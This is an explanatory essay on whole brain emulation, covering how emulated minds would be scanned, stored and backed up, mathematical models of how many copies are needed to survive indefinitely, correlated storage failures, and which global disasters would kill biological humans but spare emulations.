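# How hard emulated minds would be to eradicate, and what that means for existential risk

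## What are emulated minds, and what would it mean to eradicate them?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of reproducing a particular brain in software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the brain would. The result is an emulation, which older texts also call an "upload" or an "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so claims about how such minds would live or die rest on mathematical models, analogies with existing technology and philosophical argument.

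An emulation would be software, which people routinely copy, save and restart. Many writers infer that a population of emulations could survive disasters that would kill every biological human. Not everyone finds this reassuring, since it may also be impossible to stop a mind that nobody can delete. The inference also requires a careful definition of eradication, because it is much harder to tell whether a population has died out when some of its members may be stored as data than when all of them are human.

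### From a brain to a saved file

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the best-known technical plan for emulating a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, built on a 2007 workshop of experts in neuroscience, scanning and computing.

Emulation starts with a scan, in which technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. The workshop's rough consensus was that the images would have to resolve 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. Magnetic resonance imaging would leave the brain intact, but it cannot get near that resolution because the diffusion of water in living tissue blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres. Scanning would therefore probably destroy the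 original brains of the first people to become emulations.

Software then aligns the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Anatomy alone leaves many quantities unknown, such as how strongly a given synapse acts. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) therefore also want recordings of living brains, to set those quantities and to check the finished model.

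Running the model means computing, moment by moment, how each part changes in response to the parts connected to it. The emulation also needs a body, simulated or robotic, to supply sensations and carry out movements. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay on the economics of emulation, Hanson (1994) expected an emulation with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide.

Saving an emulated mind is the easy part, because at any instant the model is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, which a program can write to disk or tape and load again later. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, or 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At the same rate, a human brain, with some 86 billion neurons, would need roughly 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, a small fraction of the storage in a modern data centre. The microscope images of the brain would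 take up about a million times more space, at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, but the finished model could run without them. These sizes assume fairly simple model neurons. If a working mind turns out to need molecular detail, each saved copy would be far larger, and keeping many copies would be far more expensive.

### What has to be true for the result to be a mind

In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. Letters, videos and chatbots that resemble a dead person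 therefore don't count as survivors, because they are not stored copies of that person.

Several things must hold for an emulation to work, and nobody has shown that they do. Whatever in the brain affects behaviour has to be computable on a machine that someone can build. The brain, perhaps with a few other parts of the body, has to be enough to produce the behaviour. The builders have to understand the smallest parts they include, though they may need little understanding of the whole. Hanson compares the job to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she understands the language it is written in.

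The most important assumption is scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the finer structure makes no difference to what happens above. Computers have this property, since one can predict a chip's logic without tracking its electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. Some evidence on brains is discouraging, because experimenters have swayed an animal's sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron, which shows that small disturbances sometimes grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains lack scale separation. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants placed the required level of detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two thought a coarser model would do, and two thought the first emulations might have to represent protein complexes. Zanichelli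 and colleagues still treated the question as open in 2025.

Even a good emulation would not behave exactly like its original, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic. The test is whether the emulation stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. Passing this test would not show that the emulation is conscious or is the same person as the original, but it could do a human job without anyone having answered those questions.

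### How far the research has come

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by autumn 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams only for very small animals. They had about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans* and, for the adult fruit fly, fully checked diagrams of a female brain and a male's entire central nervous system. Several teams had imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and were still checking the tracing.

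Researchers have since built models from the diagrams. Fly models now cover the whole brain and have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming work, and worm models with simulated bodies reproduce some basic behaviours. None of these models is a faithful emulation, even of a worm. The most complete recordings of neural activity captured about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm at once. Zanichelli and colleagues graded existing models on ten qualities, and none scored highly on all ten.

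Mammals are much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest such human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a human brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Some groups have run networks approaching the human brain in size on large computer clusters, but these don't emulate anyone because they use simplified neurons and aren't based on any actual person's wiring.

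The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen quickly, from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Schons, judged that better automated tracing had brought the cost of correction down to about that of imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre samples. Recording neural activity is a harder problem, because physics limits how many neurons anyone can record at once in a living mammal. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is probably still a few decades away.

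### The idea that copies protect a mind

People hoped to outlive the body by these means before there were technical plans for doing so. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the hope to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people living indefinitely by replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts. In Arthur C. Clarke's 1956 novel *The City and the Stars*, a central computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants and gives them new bodies.

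Prisco (2010), in *First mind uploading proposal, 1971*, credits the first proper proposal to George Martin, a researcher on ageing at the University of Washington. Martin suggested preserving brains at low temperature until a later generation could read out their contents into computers. In the passage Prisco reprints, the plan protects the mind by moving it out of tissue that decays, and does not rely on duplicates. Martin also took it on faith that humanity would not destroy itself and its planet in the meantime. Later writers instead treated emulation as a way to survive such a disaster.

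Hanson argued that if builders gave emulated brains a way to read out their state and write it back in, an owner could save backups and, after an accident, have the latest one installed in a new brain and body. He called this near immortality, for those who could afford it. The same essay also contains a reason to keep few copies. A thief who got hold of one could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. Hanson therefore expected emulations to be somewhat paranoid, perhaps housing themselves in skulls rigged to self-destruct and hesitating to travel as data over a network. An emulation that avoids making copies for fear of theft may have no backup after an accident.

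By 2008 the idea was familiar enough that Sandberg and Bostrom gave it one line, listing "back-up copies" among the benefits to individuals if emulation proved affordable and people could settle their worries about identity. Like Hanson's claim, theirs is about one person in a functioning society. A backup works in that setting because somebody is left to restore it, which isn't assured when the survival of a whole population is in question.

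### Copies, persons and three degrees of eradication

A running copy is an emulation that a computer is currently executing, so it can think and act. A stored copy is a saved state that does nothing until someone or something restarts it. Restoration means using a surviving copy to replace a destroyed one.

The number of copies, running or stored, can be much larger than the number of different people. Suppose an emulated engineer has three running copies, in three cities, and one tape in a vault that holds her state as of last January. That makes four copies, but for the purposes of human variety they count as one engineer, even though the running copies have been growing apart since they began to have different experiences. A population of different people has to originate from different brains. This matters in practice because Hanson expected the economics of copying to favour a few successful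 originals, so a billion running copies could include rather few different people. In one of the essay's examples, a large share of all contract lawyers might be copies of a single lawyer.

Suppose someone wants to get rid of the engineer. The mildest option is to stop every running copy, which cutting the power in three cities would do. But the tape would survive, and anyone who loaded it would get back the engineer as she was in January. The only permanent loss would be what the three copies learned and how they changed after that date.

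Destroying every stored copy goes further, but only when combined with the first step. Burning the tape achieves little while even one copy is running, because that copy can save itself again. An attacker has to reach all four copies before a survivor can make a fifth.

The remaining way to eradicate an emulated mind is to leave the tape alone and remove the means to run it. A saved brain state is useless without a suitable computer, electricity, the emulator program and the simulated body that goes with it. Pohl and Moravec (1993), in *Souls in Silicon*, a popular article on machine-stored minds, promise the reader eternity, but only "as long as you go on paying your utility bills." But if someone rebuilds the machines in five hundred years and can still read the tape, the engineer has only been paused. Removing the means therefore counts as eradication only if it is permanent, and an observer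 at the time may be unable to tell whether it is.

Eradicating an emulated mind means destroying every running and stored copy of it, or permanently removing the means to run them. Eradicating a population means doing this to every person in it. If only the engineer survives, she can copy herself until the population is as large as before, but everyone else is still dead.

### Existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." This definition does not mention biological humans, so emulations can count too.

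Extinction is only one way to meet the definition. Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop beyond its present form. In a "shriek", an advanced successor to humanity arises but realises only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably until the things people value have almost disappeared.

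If the engineer's tape were the last trace of intelligent life and nobody would ever load it, it would be debatable whether intelligent life had been annihilated, but its potential would be gone, so the second half of the definition would still apply. Survival in Bostrom's sense requires copies that are running or will one day be run, and that still have a future open to them. Being hard to eradicate helps mainly against bangs. It guarantees nothing against the other three classes, and a population that nobody can remove could even keep a shriek in place.

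## How much does each extra copy reduce the chance of losing them all?

Emulations might outlast a sudden disaster because each extra copy, if it fails independently of the others, makes losing them all less likely. If one copy has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, and a second copy elsewhere runs the same risk independently, the chance of losing both that year is 1 per cent. A third such copy lowers it to 0.1 per cent. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, modelled how many copies something would need to have a chance of surviving forever. Their model applies to anything that can be restored from a backup, not only emulated minds.

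### The basic model

Time passes in equal periods, such as years. In each period, every copy has the same chance µ of being destroyed, where µ is strictly between zero and one. Copies fail independently, so one copy's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. A copy of a survivor replaces each copy that fails, and Sandberg and Armstrong assume that copying takes much less time than copies usually last, so every period begins with N copies. The population dies out only if all N fail in the same period, which has a chance of µ^N.

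Each extra copy multiplies the remaining risk by µ, so it removes nine-tenths of that risk if µ is 0.1 but only half if µ is 0.5. With µ at 0.1 a year, five copies have a 1 in 100,000 chance of all being lost in any given year, or about 1 per cent over 1,000 years.

### Why the number of copies has to grow

Over 100,000 years, the same five copies have a 63 per cent chance of dying out, and over a million years they almost certainly will. The chance of surviving t periods is (1 − µ^N)^t, which approaches zero as t increases, however large N is. Ten copies would have only about a 10 per cent chance of dying out in a billion years, but they too would die out eventually. A population facing a constant µ can survive forever only if it keeps adding copies so that the yearly risk keeps falling.

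The risk also has to fall fast enough. If N(t) is the number of copies in period t, the chance of surviving every period is the product

(1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …

By a standard theorem, this product stays above zero if and only if no single factor is zero and the risks of all future periods, µ^N(1) + µ^N(2) + µ^N(3) + …, add up to a finite total.

One way to achieve this is to add one copy a year, since µ + µ² + µ³ + … is a geometric series with a finite sum. Eubanks's *Survival Strategies* (2008) had already covered this case using hard drives. Even if each drive has a 50 per cent chance of failing every year and the owner starts with only one drive, the data have a 28.9 per cent chance of lasting forever.

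Sandberg and Armstrong showed that much slower growth is enough. Let N(t) = log_a(t), the power of a that equals t, with a between 1 and 1/µ. The risk in period t is then µ^(log_a(t)), which equals t^(log_a(µ)) because both have the base-a logarithm log_a(t) × log_a(µ). Since µ is smaller than 1/a, log_a(µ) is below −1. The risk is therefore 1/t^b for some b greater than 1, and the sum of the risks over all periods is finite, as comparison with the area under the curve 1/x^b shows. If a equals 1/µ, the risk is 1/t, so the sum grows without limit and the population is certain to die out. A larger a also fails, because the number of copies grows even more slowly.

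The formula needs a correction for the first period, because log_a(1) is zero and there would be no copies. Adding a constant of at least one to log_a(t) fixes this, and the sum remains finite.

For example, with µ = 0.1 and a = 5, an owner who begins with five copies adds a sixth in year 5, a seventh in year 25, an eighth in year 125, and so on, waiting until the population is five times as old before each addition. After a billion years there are 17 copies. The chance that this population ever dies out is about 1 in 12,500. If the owner follows the same schedule but begins with a single copy, that chance is about 56 per cent, because much of the danger comes in the first few years.

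Almost all the copying in such a scheme replaces losses. On average, a share µ of the copies fails each period, so the survivors have to multiply by about 1/(1 − µ) to restore the count, or 1.11 if µ is 0.1. Sandberg and Armstrong mistakenly treat µ as the share that survives in their formula, so they give this limit as 1/µ, which would be 10. Their conclusion that the required rate of copying stays bounded is still correct.

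Physics permits far faster growth than this. Because nothing travels faster than light, the copies must lie within a sphere whose volume grows as t³. Each copy needs some matter and energy, so the number of copies can grow no faster than that. Eventually the accelerating expansion of the universe would put new material out of reach. The number of copies would then stop growing, and the argument against a fixed N would apply again. Matter may also be too unstable to store information forever. These limits rule out guaranteed immortality, but they hardly matter over the next million years, when a logarithmic schedule requires very few copies.

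### If each copy becomes safer over time

Copies might also become more reliable, perhaps because their owners learn from past failures. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a risk that falls as µ(t) = kt^(−α), where k is the risk in the first year and α sets how quickly the risk declines. With α = 0.5, the risk to each copy halves whenever the population's age quadruples.

The paper rescales time so that a copy faces the same risk in each unit of the new time, then applies the logarithmic result. It finds that if α is below 1, the number of copies should grow in proportion to (1 − α)log(t). If α is above 1, even a single copy has a chance of lasting forever, because its total risk over all time is finite.

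However, rescaling time also changes how often lost copies are replaced. With α = 0.5, one unit of the new time covers about ten times as many years in year 100 as in year 1, and about 100 times as many in year 10,000. The model allows one round of replacement per unit, so rounds become less frequent as the risk falls. The chance that a given copy fails between rounds therefore never falls, so the population still has to grow.

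Suppose instead that owners keep restoring lost copies once a year. The chance that all N copies fail in year t is (kt^(−α))^N, or k^N × t^(−αN). If k is below one, these risks have a finite sum whenever αN is greater than 1, so any constant number of copies above 1/α gives a nonzero chance of never losing them all. That means three copies if α is 0.5, five if it is 0.25 and eleven if it is 0.1. When α is exactly 1, two copies are enough, and Sandberg and Armstrong reach the same answer for this case. Owners who keep restoring copies every year therefore don't need to keep adding more, provided that the risk keeps falling and the copies fail independently.

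### Common-mode risk

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A common-mode risk strikes all copies together, so adding copies does not reduce it. It could be a disaster that reaches every site or a flaw in software that every copy uses. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such risks to matter more in practice than many separate failures occurring in the same period.

If the yearly chance of a common-mode loss is c, the chance that at least one copy survives the year is (1 − c)(1 − µ^N). Adding copies brings the second factor closer to one but doesn't change the first. The table uses µ = 0.1 a year and shows the effect of adding a common-mode risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

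| Copies | Total loss in one year, independent failures only | Total loss within 1,000 years, independent failures only | Total loss within 1,000 years, with common-mode risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 2 | 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 64% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 63% |

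The fifth copy cuts the 1,000-year chance of losing every copy from about 10 per cent to 1 per cent if there is no common-mode risk, but only from 67 to 64 per cent if there is. With that risk, the next five copies together lower the chance by less than one percentage point. An owner with five copies would gain much more by reducing the common-mode risk to 0.01 per cent a year, which would lower the 1,000-year chance to about 10 per cent. As a rule of thumb, extra copies help little once µ^N is well below the common-mode risk, c. In this example, µ^N equals c at three copies.

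A constant common-mode risk also removes any chance of surviving forever. Eubanks pointed out that if some event has a fixed yearly chance ε of destroying the whole population, the chance of lasting n years can't exceed (1 − ε)^n, which falls to zero no matter how quickly the copies multiply. The common-mode risk must also decline, fast enough that its sum over all years is finite. A yearly risk proportional to 1/n^1.1 falls fast enough, but one proportional to 1/n does not.

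Data storage specialists have reached similar views. *How Few Copies* (2016), a blog post on digital preservation, calls correlated failures "the elephant in the room", because they may remove every copy at once rather than just one. *Comparing cost and performance of replication and erasure coding* (2013) warns against trusting extremely small probabilities calculated by assuming independence. Once one cause of failure becomes rare enough, other causes dominate. The table's figure of 1 in 10 billion assumes independence, so ten emulations are almost certainly less safe than it suggests, because something outside the calculation is more likely to destroy them.

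In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply the same reasoning to minds and values that an institution might want to preserve for millions of years. They argue that if the institution stores them in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. Copying therefore protects well against local accidents, but the size of the remaining risk depends on facts that the µ^N formula doesn't contain, and nobody yet has the data to estimate it.

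### When only some copies share a fate

Often a single event would destroy many copies but not all. Sandberg and Armstrong give a toy example where a fraction r of M copies always survive or fail together and the rest are independent. The linked group counts as one copy, so if each copy has a chance µ of being lost, the chance of losing them all is µ^(1+(1−r)M).

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example has ten copies, eight of them in one data centre that either survives or burns down as a whole. With µ = 0.1, M = 10 and r = 0.8, the exponent is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. Her chance of losing every copy is therefore 1 in 1,000 a year, the same as if she had three independent copies. With ten independent copies, it would be 1 in 10 billion.

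To match ten independent copies while keeping 80 per cent of them together, she would need 45: 36 in the data centre and nine elsewhere. But the 36 do no more for her survival than one would. She could get the same protection from ten copies by keeping one in the data centre and spreading the other nine. (The formula applies only if at least one copy is in the group. With r = 0 it gives an exponent of M + 1, as though there were an extra copy.)

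Sandberg and Armstrong also consider other forms of correlation. If it takes N² correlated copies to match the safety of N independent ones, the population has to grow like the square of the logarithm of time, which is still very slow. If it takes exponentially many, the population has to grow roughly linearly with time. All of these results assume that adding enough copies can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero, which isn't true if the copies share a constant common-mode risk.

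A single value of r cannot fully describe real failures. In *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006) studied failure records from three groups of networked computers, including an average of 277 machines on PlanetLab, a research network. In the first half of 2004, PlanetLab had four events in which more than 35 machines failed within minutes. Small failures were common and their probability fell quickly with size, but among large failures it fell much more slowly. Nath and colleagues suspect that small and large failures had different causes, since an attack or software bug that has already hit many machines can easily hit more. The largest 1 per cent of correlated failures had a dominant effect on whether data stayed available, and they seemed the hardest to predict.

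In these records, assuming that all correlated failures are the same size led either to using 2.4 times the resources needed or to missing the unavailability target by a factor of about 100. Beyond a certain point, even doubling or tripling the number of pieces brought little benefit for several common storage schemes.

Some of this applies only loosely to emulations. The schemes with strongly diminishing returns included ones that need half of all pieces, or a majority of replicas, to be available, whereas one intact copy is enough to restore an emulation. Nath and colleagues found that a scheme with four full replicas, any one of which would do, was about 100 times less likely to be unavailable than one that needed eight of sixteen fragments. A calculation that assumed independent failures had favoured the fragments by a factor of about 30. Their records are good evidence that failures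 cluster, but they cover machines that were unreachable, not permanently destroyed, so we can't use them to estimate how often a cluster would wipe out a population of minds.

### Noticing and replacing lost copies

The formula µ^N also applies only if someone notices and repairs each loss before the next period. Suppose an owner has five independent copies, each with a 10 per cent yearly risk of failure, and checks them and replaces any losses only once a decade. Each copy then has a 65 per cent chance of failing between checks, and the chance that all five fail is about 12 per cent per decade. Total loss is almost certain within 1,000 years. If the owner checks and replaces the same copies monthly, the chance of total loss is about 1 in 1.6 billion a year.

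In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues modelled a pair of disks holding the same data. They used manufacturers' figures and assumed that silent faults are five times as common as obvious ones. The pair lasts 32 years on average before losing data if nobody checks for silent faults, and about 6,100 years with three checks a year. If one fault makes the next arrive ten times sooner, the 6,100 years drops to about 610, and Baker and colleagues thought the true effect of correlation could be far larger than tenfold. In their model, strong correlation can cancel much or all of the gain from adding more replicas.

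Altman and Landau (2019), in *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies*, ran hundreds of thousands of simulations of document collections on servers belonging to separate institutions. Over long periods, no reasonable number of copies prevented serious losses unless someone audited them by checking every copy and repairing the damaged ones. Three copies with yearly audits did better than five without. When they added frequent shocks that each destroyed three servers, even nine copies with monthly audits could not protect the collection from total loss, but eight copies with weekly audits might. Nine copies can survive one such shock, but all of them may be lost if more shocks arrive before the owner replaces the destroyed copies.

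Waiting to make repairs in batches is risky for the same reason. *Correlated Failures* (2021), a review of storage research, gives the example of a system that can tolerate four failures. Waiting for three before repairing anything would seem safe if failures were independent, but they tend to happen together, so the fourth and fifth may well occur during the repair.

For emulations, this suggests that a backup tape in a vault is a weaker safeguard than it looks. When a running copy stops, the people who deal with it are likely to notice. A stored copy is inactive whether or not it is damaged, so its owner may discover the damage only when trying to load it. Baker and colleagues note that checking offline media is slow and expensive, and that handling and reading tapes can itself damage them. Offline storage protects against some attacks, so a tape is still worth keeping, but somebody has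 to keep checking it.

Restoration can also go wrong, because a system that looks after copies might miss a loss or replace a good copy with a faulty one. If every copy relies on the same system, its errors are a common-mode risk from inside the population. Sandberg and Armstrong propose running several independent copy-management systems. These can fail too, so their number should also grow with the logarithm of time, and a higher-level system should replace any that break. The result resembles a tree that very slowly grows taller, with copies as leaves and management systems as branches. This structure helps against internal errors only if the management systems don't share a flaw, and it doesn't protect against disasters from outside.

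Minds might be harder to check for damage than documents. If two stored copies of a document differ, an archivist knows there has been an error. Two running copies of the engineer will have diverged anyway, so comparing their current states wouldn't show which differences were damage. If a copy with an unnoticed fault is then used for later restorations, the number of undamaged copies falls even though the total stays the same.

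Finally, the model assumes that copies are destroyed by chance, but an attacker would choose targets deliberately. Someone who wants to eliminate the engineer would look for all her copies, and a list of backup sites found at one location could lead to the rest. The chance of losing the fifth copy after the other four may then be close to one, even if the sites are on different continents and have nothing physical in common. More copies might even increase the danger to each. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that a large collection of backups could tempt terrorists. In that case, µ would rise with N, and the benefit of an extra copy would depend on how well its owner could hide or defend it.

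## Which disasters would kill biological humans but spare emulations?

A disaster can stop a running emulation by damaging its computer, or by killing the people who keep that computer powered and repaired. A biological virus can only do the second, while a nuclear warhead can do both. Every data centre today depends on human staff, a power supply that other people maintain, and spare parts from distant factories. A self-sufficient site, which could power, repair and replace its own computers without outside supplies, would remove this dependence, but nobody has built one.

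The evidence about people is better than anything available for emulations, since it includes fossils, recent pandemics and a good deal of modelling.

### How dangerous natural disasters can be

Humans have survived asteroids, eruptions and disease for so long that the yearly risk of extinction from them can't be very high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate a limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If extinction has a constant chance r each year, the chance of surviving t years is about e^(−rt). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be only 10 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, and less than one in a million at 1 in 14,000. The paper concludes that the yearly risk from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the record starts with the genus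 *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

Only a surviving species can look back at its record, so a long record might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of this bias with several models of how long a species takes to become capable of such research. In the simplest model, the bias raises the upper limit on extinction risk by less than a factor of two. A species that survived a high risk by luck would most likely have developed science early, and so would see only a short record. The argument fails if science had almost no chance of appearing in the first 200,000 years, which they find implausible.

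A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 1 in 870 per century. So even if no natural disaster could harm emulations, they would probably lower the chance of natural causes ending all intelligent life by at most about 0.1 percentage points per century. Human-made risks are probably much larger, but the calculation excludes them because our ancestors never faced nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

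We also can't infer much about the risks to computers from humanity's record of survival. Solar storms did no harm to people without electricity, but they can damage a modern power grid. Electronic computers have existed for only about 80 years, and applying the same calculation to that period would rule out only yearly risks above about 3 per cent.

### Pandemics

To cause extinction, a disease has to reach nearly everyone and leave almost no one who can resist it or recover. Isolation makes this difficult. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on which parts of the world would best withstand a global catastrophe. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected in 2020 and 2021, while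 the rest had 166.5 more. Covid killed only a small share of the people it infected, so these figures show that border controls can work, but not that they would work against a much worse disease.

The worst known epidemics followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. The indigenous population fell by about 90 per cent, largely through disease, but many communities survived. Anyone who argues that a natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions such as air travel have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times on the tightest of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bounds.

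An engineered pathogen could be different because its makers might design it to get past these defences. Gopal and colleagues (2023) describe a "stealth" pandemic, in which an agent with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before causing symptoms, by which time closing borders would be too late. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) thought extinction by this route extremely unlikely, though they did not rule it out. These are informed judgements, and very little data exists that could settle the disagreement.

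Mirror bacteria may be the clearest example of a threat that endangers living things but not machines. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing organisms. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because such bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Closing an island's ports might not save its crops, since the wind could carry the bacteria there.

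An engineered pandemic would not directly harm emulations, because pathogens cannot infect processors. But Jehn and colleagues include a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work among the possible causes of a worldwide infrastructure collapse. Emulations would then lose power once backup generators ran out of fuel. How much this matters depends on how many people survive. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considers a pandemic that kills half of humanity but damages no buildings or machines. That would still leave about 4 billion people, some of whom could keep data centres running. If only a few thousand people survived, they would have more urgent work than running data centres.

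A severe pandemic is therefore the best case for emulations at a self-sufficient site and a poor one for emulations that need human technicians.

### Nuclear winter, asteroids and supervolcanoes

These disasters could each kill most people by blocking sunlight until crops fail. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block the sunlight. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that rain and settling remove smoke from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. Land then cools rapidly, rainfall patterns change within two weeks, and crops and livestock produce less food.

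Nobody knows how severe the climate effects of a nuclear war would be. Many older studies assumed that tens of thousands of large warheads would explode, while the largest of the National Academies' four scenarios involves 2,000. The amount of soot depends on what is in modern cities, how much of it burns and how high the smoke rises, all of which researchers understand poorly. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Reisner and colleagues expected fires to produce and spread much less soot, with milder effects. Ross (2025) describes scientists as divided over how nuclear war would affect the climate. The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own, gave no death toll in its summary and was not asked to consider radioactive fallout.

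Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. Rodriguez looked for a plausible way nuclear winter could cause extinction and did not find one. Her nuclear scenario assumes that 90 per cent of people die and the environmental effects last five to ten years. In the harshest scenario she had written up, which adds biological weapons, 99.99 per cent die and about 800,000 remain. These figures are assumptions she chose to test whether civilisation could recover, not forecasts.

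Most survivors would probably be in the Southern Hemisphere, which has no nuclear-armed states and where large oceans moderate the cooling. Jehn and colleagues rate Australia as the most resilient country overall because it grows a lot of food and has varied climates, a long growing season and its own coal and gas. New Zealand also does well, despite its small industrial base and active volcanoes. The rankings partly reflect how often the literature mentions each country, and they found no place safe from every hazard.

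Asteroids and volcanoes can darken the sky too, but they rarely darken it enough to threaten the species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that asteroids at least 1 kilometre across hit Earth about every 500,000 years on average, and those over 5 kilometres every 6 million years. An impact throws up enough dust and sulphur to severely disrupt photosynthesis about once every 15 million years. Astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth, and Ord puts the chance of one bigger than a kilometre hitting in the next century at about 1 in 120,000.

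Very large eruptions are more common. By one estimate, a volcano ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material about once every 17,000 years. If so, our species has survived about a dozen such eruptions. The largest of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have linked it to a collapse in human numbers, but communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no sign of a collapse at the time. Climate records that average over decades could still miss a severe winter lasting a few years. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that geologists have linked to mass extinctions, occur about once every 20 to 30 million years.

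During a ten-year winter, people would have to find food every day, but emulations would not, and the cold air would make their computers easier to cool. A stored copy could also survive the winter without using any energy, provided its storage medium lasted.

These disasters would still affect computers more directly than a pandemic would. Nuclear blasts would destroy data centres in or near targeted cities, and a warhead exploding at high altitude could damage electronics over a wide area. Volcanic ash can disrupt water and energy supplies across a continent. In 2022 the Hunga Tonga eruption cut Tonga's domestic and international communication cables, which would have isolated any emulations there without killing them. Solar panels would produce less power under a darkened sky, and wind turbines probably would too. Frost might damage most drinking-water systems north of 25 degrees latitude,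 which would be a problem for any data centre cooled with mains water.

The best refuges for people may be bad places for emulations. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow more food than they need, and some communities there could return to traditional ways of life. But neither country has the industry to keep a data centre running without trade.

### Extreme heat and unbreathable air

Sweating stops cooling people when the air is hot and humid enough. Above a wet-bulb temperature (the reading from a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) of about 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade would overheat within hours. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a rough estimate from 2009 of a 1 per cent chance of 20 degrees of warming, which would make most of the planet uninhabitable in this way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed its likely range for the warming from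 a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5–4°C, so 20 degrees now looks less plausible. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, while Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have studied the worst cases too little to be confident.

Processors normally run at temperatures that would kill a person, so hotter weather mainly makes them more expensive to cool. Their owners could install more cooling equipment or move them towards the poles. People could also retreat indoors or migrate, but sheltering or moving their crops and livestock would be much harder. Warming is slow enough that both populations would have decades to adapt, and a smaller human population at high latitudes could keep some data centres running. Emulations that depend on people would be in danger if warming caused wars or wrecked the economy, well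 before it became too hot for the machines.

The loss of breathable air would differ most in its effects on biological humans and emulations. People die within minutes without oxygen, and high concentrations of carbon dioxide are toxic even when there is plenty of oxygen. Processors don't need breathable air, although air-cooled ones need some gas to carry away their heat. Diesel generators and gas-fired power stations can't burn fuel without oxygen, but nuclear reactors, dams and solar panels could power the emulations for as long as they could run without human operators.

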